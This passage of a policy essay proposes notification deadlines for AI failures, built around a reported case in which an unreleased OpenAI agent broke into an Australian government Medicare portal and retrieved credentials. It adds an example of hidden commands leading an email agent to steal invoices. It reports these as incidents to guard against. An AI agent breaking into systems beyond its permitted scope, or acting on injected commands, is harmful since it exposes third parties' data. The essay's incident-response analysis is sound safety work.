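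Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response to the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of billions of training and evaluation runs for similar cases. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

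| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 |
| Internal record to email | 29 |
| Email to portal offline | 5 |

Only better monitoring, not a deadline for notice, could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew of the breach. A 24-hour limit starting on 12 August would have saved four weeks, far more than the 36 hours Services Australia could have saved by reading its email at once. But the delay in reading the email points to a gap in most rules on notice, because a developer can comply by sending a message that nobody reads. A rule could require the developer to get an acknowledgement within a day or try another contact.

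The email was also wrong about credentials. It said that OpenAI's review had "found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials", but OpenAI's later statement, as IT-Online reports it, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. On 18 September, before that statement, a briefing for the responsible minister repeated that there was no evidence of access to credentials and described the incident as low impact. People who relied on either document would have had less reason to change the passwords.

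OpenAI published its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

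### What the rules would have required

The next table applies each rule to these facts, taking 12 August as the day OpenAI became aware.

| Rule | Would it have applied? | Report due if it had |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No. The agent was not a high-risk system on the EU market | 27 August |
| Code of Practice | Doubtful. The model was unreleased and the portal was outside the EU | 17 August |
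| Cyber Resilience Act | No. The law covers a manufacturer's own products, and the flaw was in the portal | 13 August |
| SB 53 | Probably not. Nobody was hurt and there was no catastrophe | 27 August |
| RAISE Act | No. It had not taken effect | 15 August |

These dates all fall before 10 September, so any of the five rules would have produced an earlier report. But the report would have gone to an authority in Europe, California or New York, and none of the rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

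Australian law may not have required it either. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* cites a report by the broadcaster ABC that government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said that incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on all three counts. The government plans to pass an AI safety law in early 2027.

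Services Australia was a third party whose system the agent had broken into. Nobody outside OpenAI used the model, so no deployer had a product to check. The case is good evidence of how slowly a developer can pass on bad news when it has no deadline, and it shows that a schedule for notice has to include people who have no contract with the developer. It doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated its paying customers.

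### Deadlines that developers set for themselves

Six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on unexpected behaviour in its models. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed deadline.

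The cases with the most at stake for outsiders can therefore take the longest. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track for large investigations, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Private warnings to victims need a separate deadline because they can't wait for a public account, which reasonably takes longer when an attack is complicated. The Australian minister's staff tried to use the framework to work out when OpenAI might make the Medicare breach public, but had to ask the company.

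OpenAI is similarly flexible about flaws it finds in other organisations' software. Its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* sets no strict publication dates, but it allows publication when attackers are already exploiting a flaw or the software's owner fails to act.

### Deadlines that developers set for customers

Developers are more willing to set dates for their customers. For example, the shutdown date of an old model is in effect a deadline for switching to a new version, but developers choose it based on their plans for older models, not on how dangerous a failure is. A deployer with a year's notice could keep running a faulty version for most of that year.

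Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against copyright claims over a model's output, provided they have put the required mitigations in place. Its documentation has in the past given customers six months from publication to adopt newly required mitigations, though requirements for new services and models could apply from launch. Customers that depend on the promise should check the current terms regularly, because Microsoft can revise them and part of the time allowed may have passed before a customer notices a new requirement.

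Six months is reasonable for an insurance-like promise, because a customer that misses the deadline loses only its protection against a lawsuit, but it is far too long for an email agent that leaks invoices. Software security has a more suitable precedent. In 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered civilian federal agencies to repair flaws that attackers were already exploiting, normally within two weeks of each flaw being added to a public list. Neither the agencies nor the software's makers decide when the two weeks start.

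Developers could attach similar deadlines to their advisories, but they would have to allow for customers who can't test a new version that quickly. The deadline for an interim measure can be much shorter than the deadline for the fix, because the interim measure can protect the product while customers test the new version.

### Early and wrong, or late

The usual argument for a long deadline is that early notices are often wrong. Anthropic's September 2025 status notice listed a model as affected by a bug, but the company later could not confirm that the bug had affected that model. Such mistakes create work for deployers, and repeated mistakes make them less likely to act on the next warning.

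The Medicare case weakens this argument, because OpenAI took four weeks and still made a serious mistake about credentials. More time doesn't guarantee accuracy, especially when the recipient has evidence that the sender lacks. Services Australia had its own server logs and could have started checking them in August.

Whether an early warning is worthwhile depends on how many deployers have to act on it. Let *q* be the chance that the suspected failure is real, *D* the number of products in which it would be dangerous, and *h* the harm per day in each. Let *M* be the number of products whose makers take an interim measure, and *c* its cost per day. If the measure prevents the harm, warning deployers now is better than waiting when

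*q* × *D* × *h* > *M* × *c*.

Suppose 10,000 deployers use the model. The failure, if real, would do $1,000 of harm a day in each of 200 products, and an interim measure costs each deployer $10 a day. If all 10,000 deployers take the measure, it costs $100,000 a day in total, and the warning is worthwhile only if the failure is more likely than not to be real. If the notice describes the suspected trigger well enough for 8,000 deployers to rule themselves out, the total falls to $20,000 a day, and a 10% chance that the failure is real is enough. These figures are invented, but they show why even a provisional description of the trigger is valuable. With one, a developer can warn deployers earlier and waste less of their time.

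### Interim notices

An interim notice followed by a full analysis warns deployers promptly without requiring the developer to claim more than it knows. Regulators already receive information this way. Article 73 lets a provider submit an incomplete first report and complete it later, and the Cyber Resilience Act has an early warning, a fuller notice and a final report. The nuclear rule's interim report serves the same purpose.

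A first notice to deployers can be half a page long. It should list the versions and access routes that may be affected, describe the suspected trigger, recommend an interim measure and give the date of the next update. The developer should send the update on that date even if it has learned nothing new, because otherwise deployers can't tell whether the investigation has ended.

Like the full analysis, the notice needs to separate what the developer has ruled out from what it has not yet checked. "We found no evidence that the model accessed credentials" could mean that staff had read every command the agent ran, or only a sample. OpenAI's email to Services Australia didn't make clear which, and the minister's briefing repeated the sentence as if it were a finding. A better sentence would have been: "We have reviewed this part of the agent's activity and found no access to credentials; until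 we finish, assume that any credentials on the server are exposed."

If the suspicion proves wrong, the developer should withdraw the notice as prominently as it sent it, so that deployers can lift their interim measures. Corrections should go to everyone who received the original notice, including companies that received it through an intermediary.

### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is an illustration. No law or industry body has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether companies could meet its deadlines. It grades failures by the harm they can do in a deployer's product, so the same failure may be urgent for an email agent and minor for a drafting assistant. The developer would choose the column for its own duties based on the worst use it can reasonably foresee.

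| | Urgent: harm is under way or hard to reverse | Serious: harm is plausible but nobody has seen it yet | Minor: harm is slight and easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer notifies deployers, affected third parties and regulators | 24 hours after it has good reason to suspect the failure | 5 days after it has good reason to suspect the failure | 30 days after confirmation |
| Each intermediary passes the notice on | 24 hours after receipt | 2 days after receipt | 7 days after receipt |
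| Deployer takes an interim measure | 24 hours after receipt | 7 days after receipt | Not required |
| Developer sends updates | Every 3 days | Every week | When its findings change |
| Developer completes the generic analysis | 14 days after its first notice | 30 days after its first notice | 90 days after its first notice |
| Deployer completes its evaluation | 7 days after the generic analysis | 30 days after the generic analysis | At its next planned test |
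| Deployer installs the fix and tests again | 7 days after the fix reaches its platform | 30 days after the fix reaches its platform | Before the old version shuts down |

In the example of the hidden commands, the developer had good reason to suspect the failure on 4 March. It would notify its customers by 5 March, a cloud platform would pass the notice on by 6 March, and the maker of an email agent would block messages to new addresses by 7 March. When the attacker tried to steal invoices on 15 April, the agent would have been unable to email new addresses for more than five weeks.

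The generic analysis would be due on 19 March, but in the example the developer did not confirm the failure until 31 March. On 19 March, the developer would therefore have to send deployers its findings so far and a new completion date. The agent's maker would finish its own evaluation later than planned. Its customers would be protected in the meantime, but the agent would go without some functions for longer, which gives the maker a reason to press the developer for the rest of the analysis.

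Many deployers could not meet the deadlines in the urgent column by themselves. A dental practice that closes on Friday afternoon, for example, won't act on a notice that arrives that evening. If the agent's supplier can restrict it for all customers at once, the contract should authorise the supplier to do so without asking each practice first. Deployers that need the agent around the clock, such as hospitals, would instead have to name a person who can receive a notice and restrict the agent at any hour.
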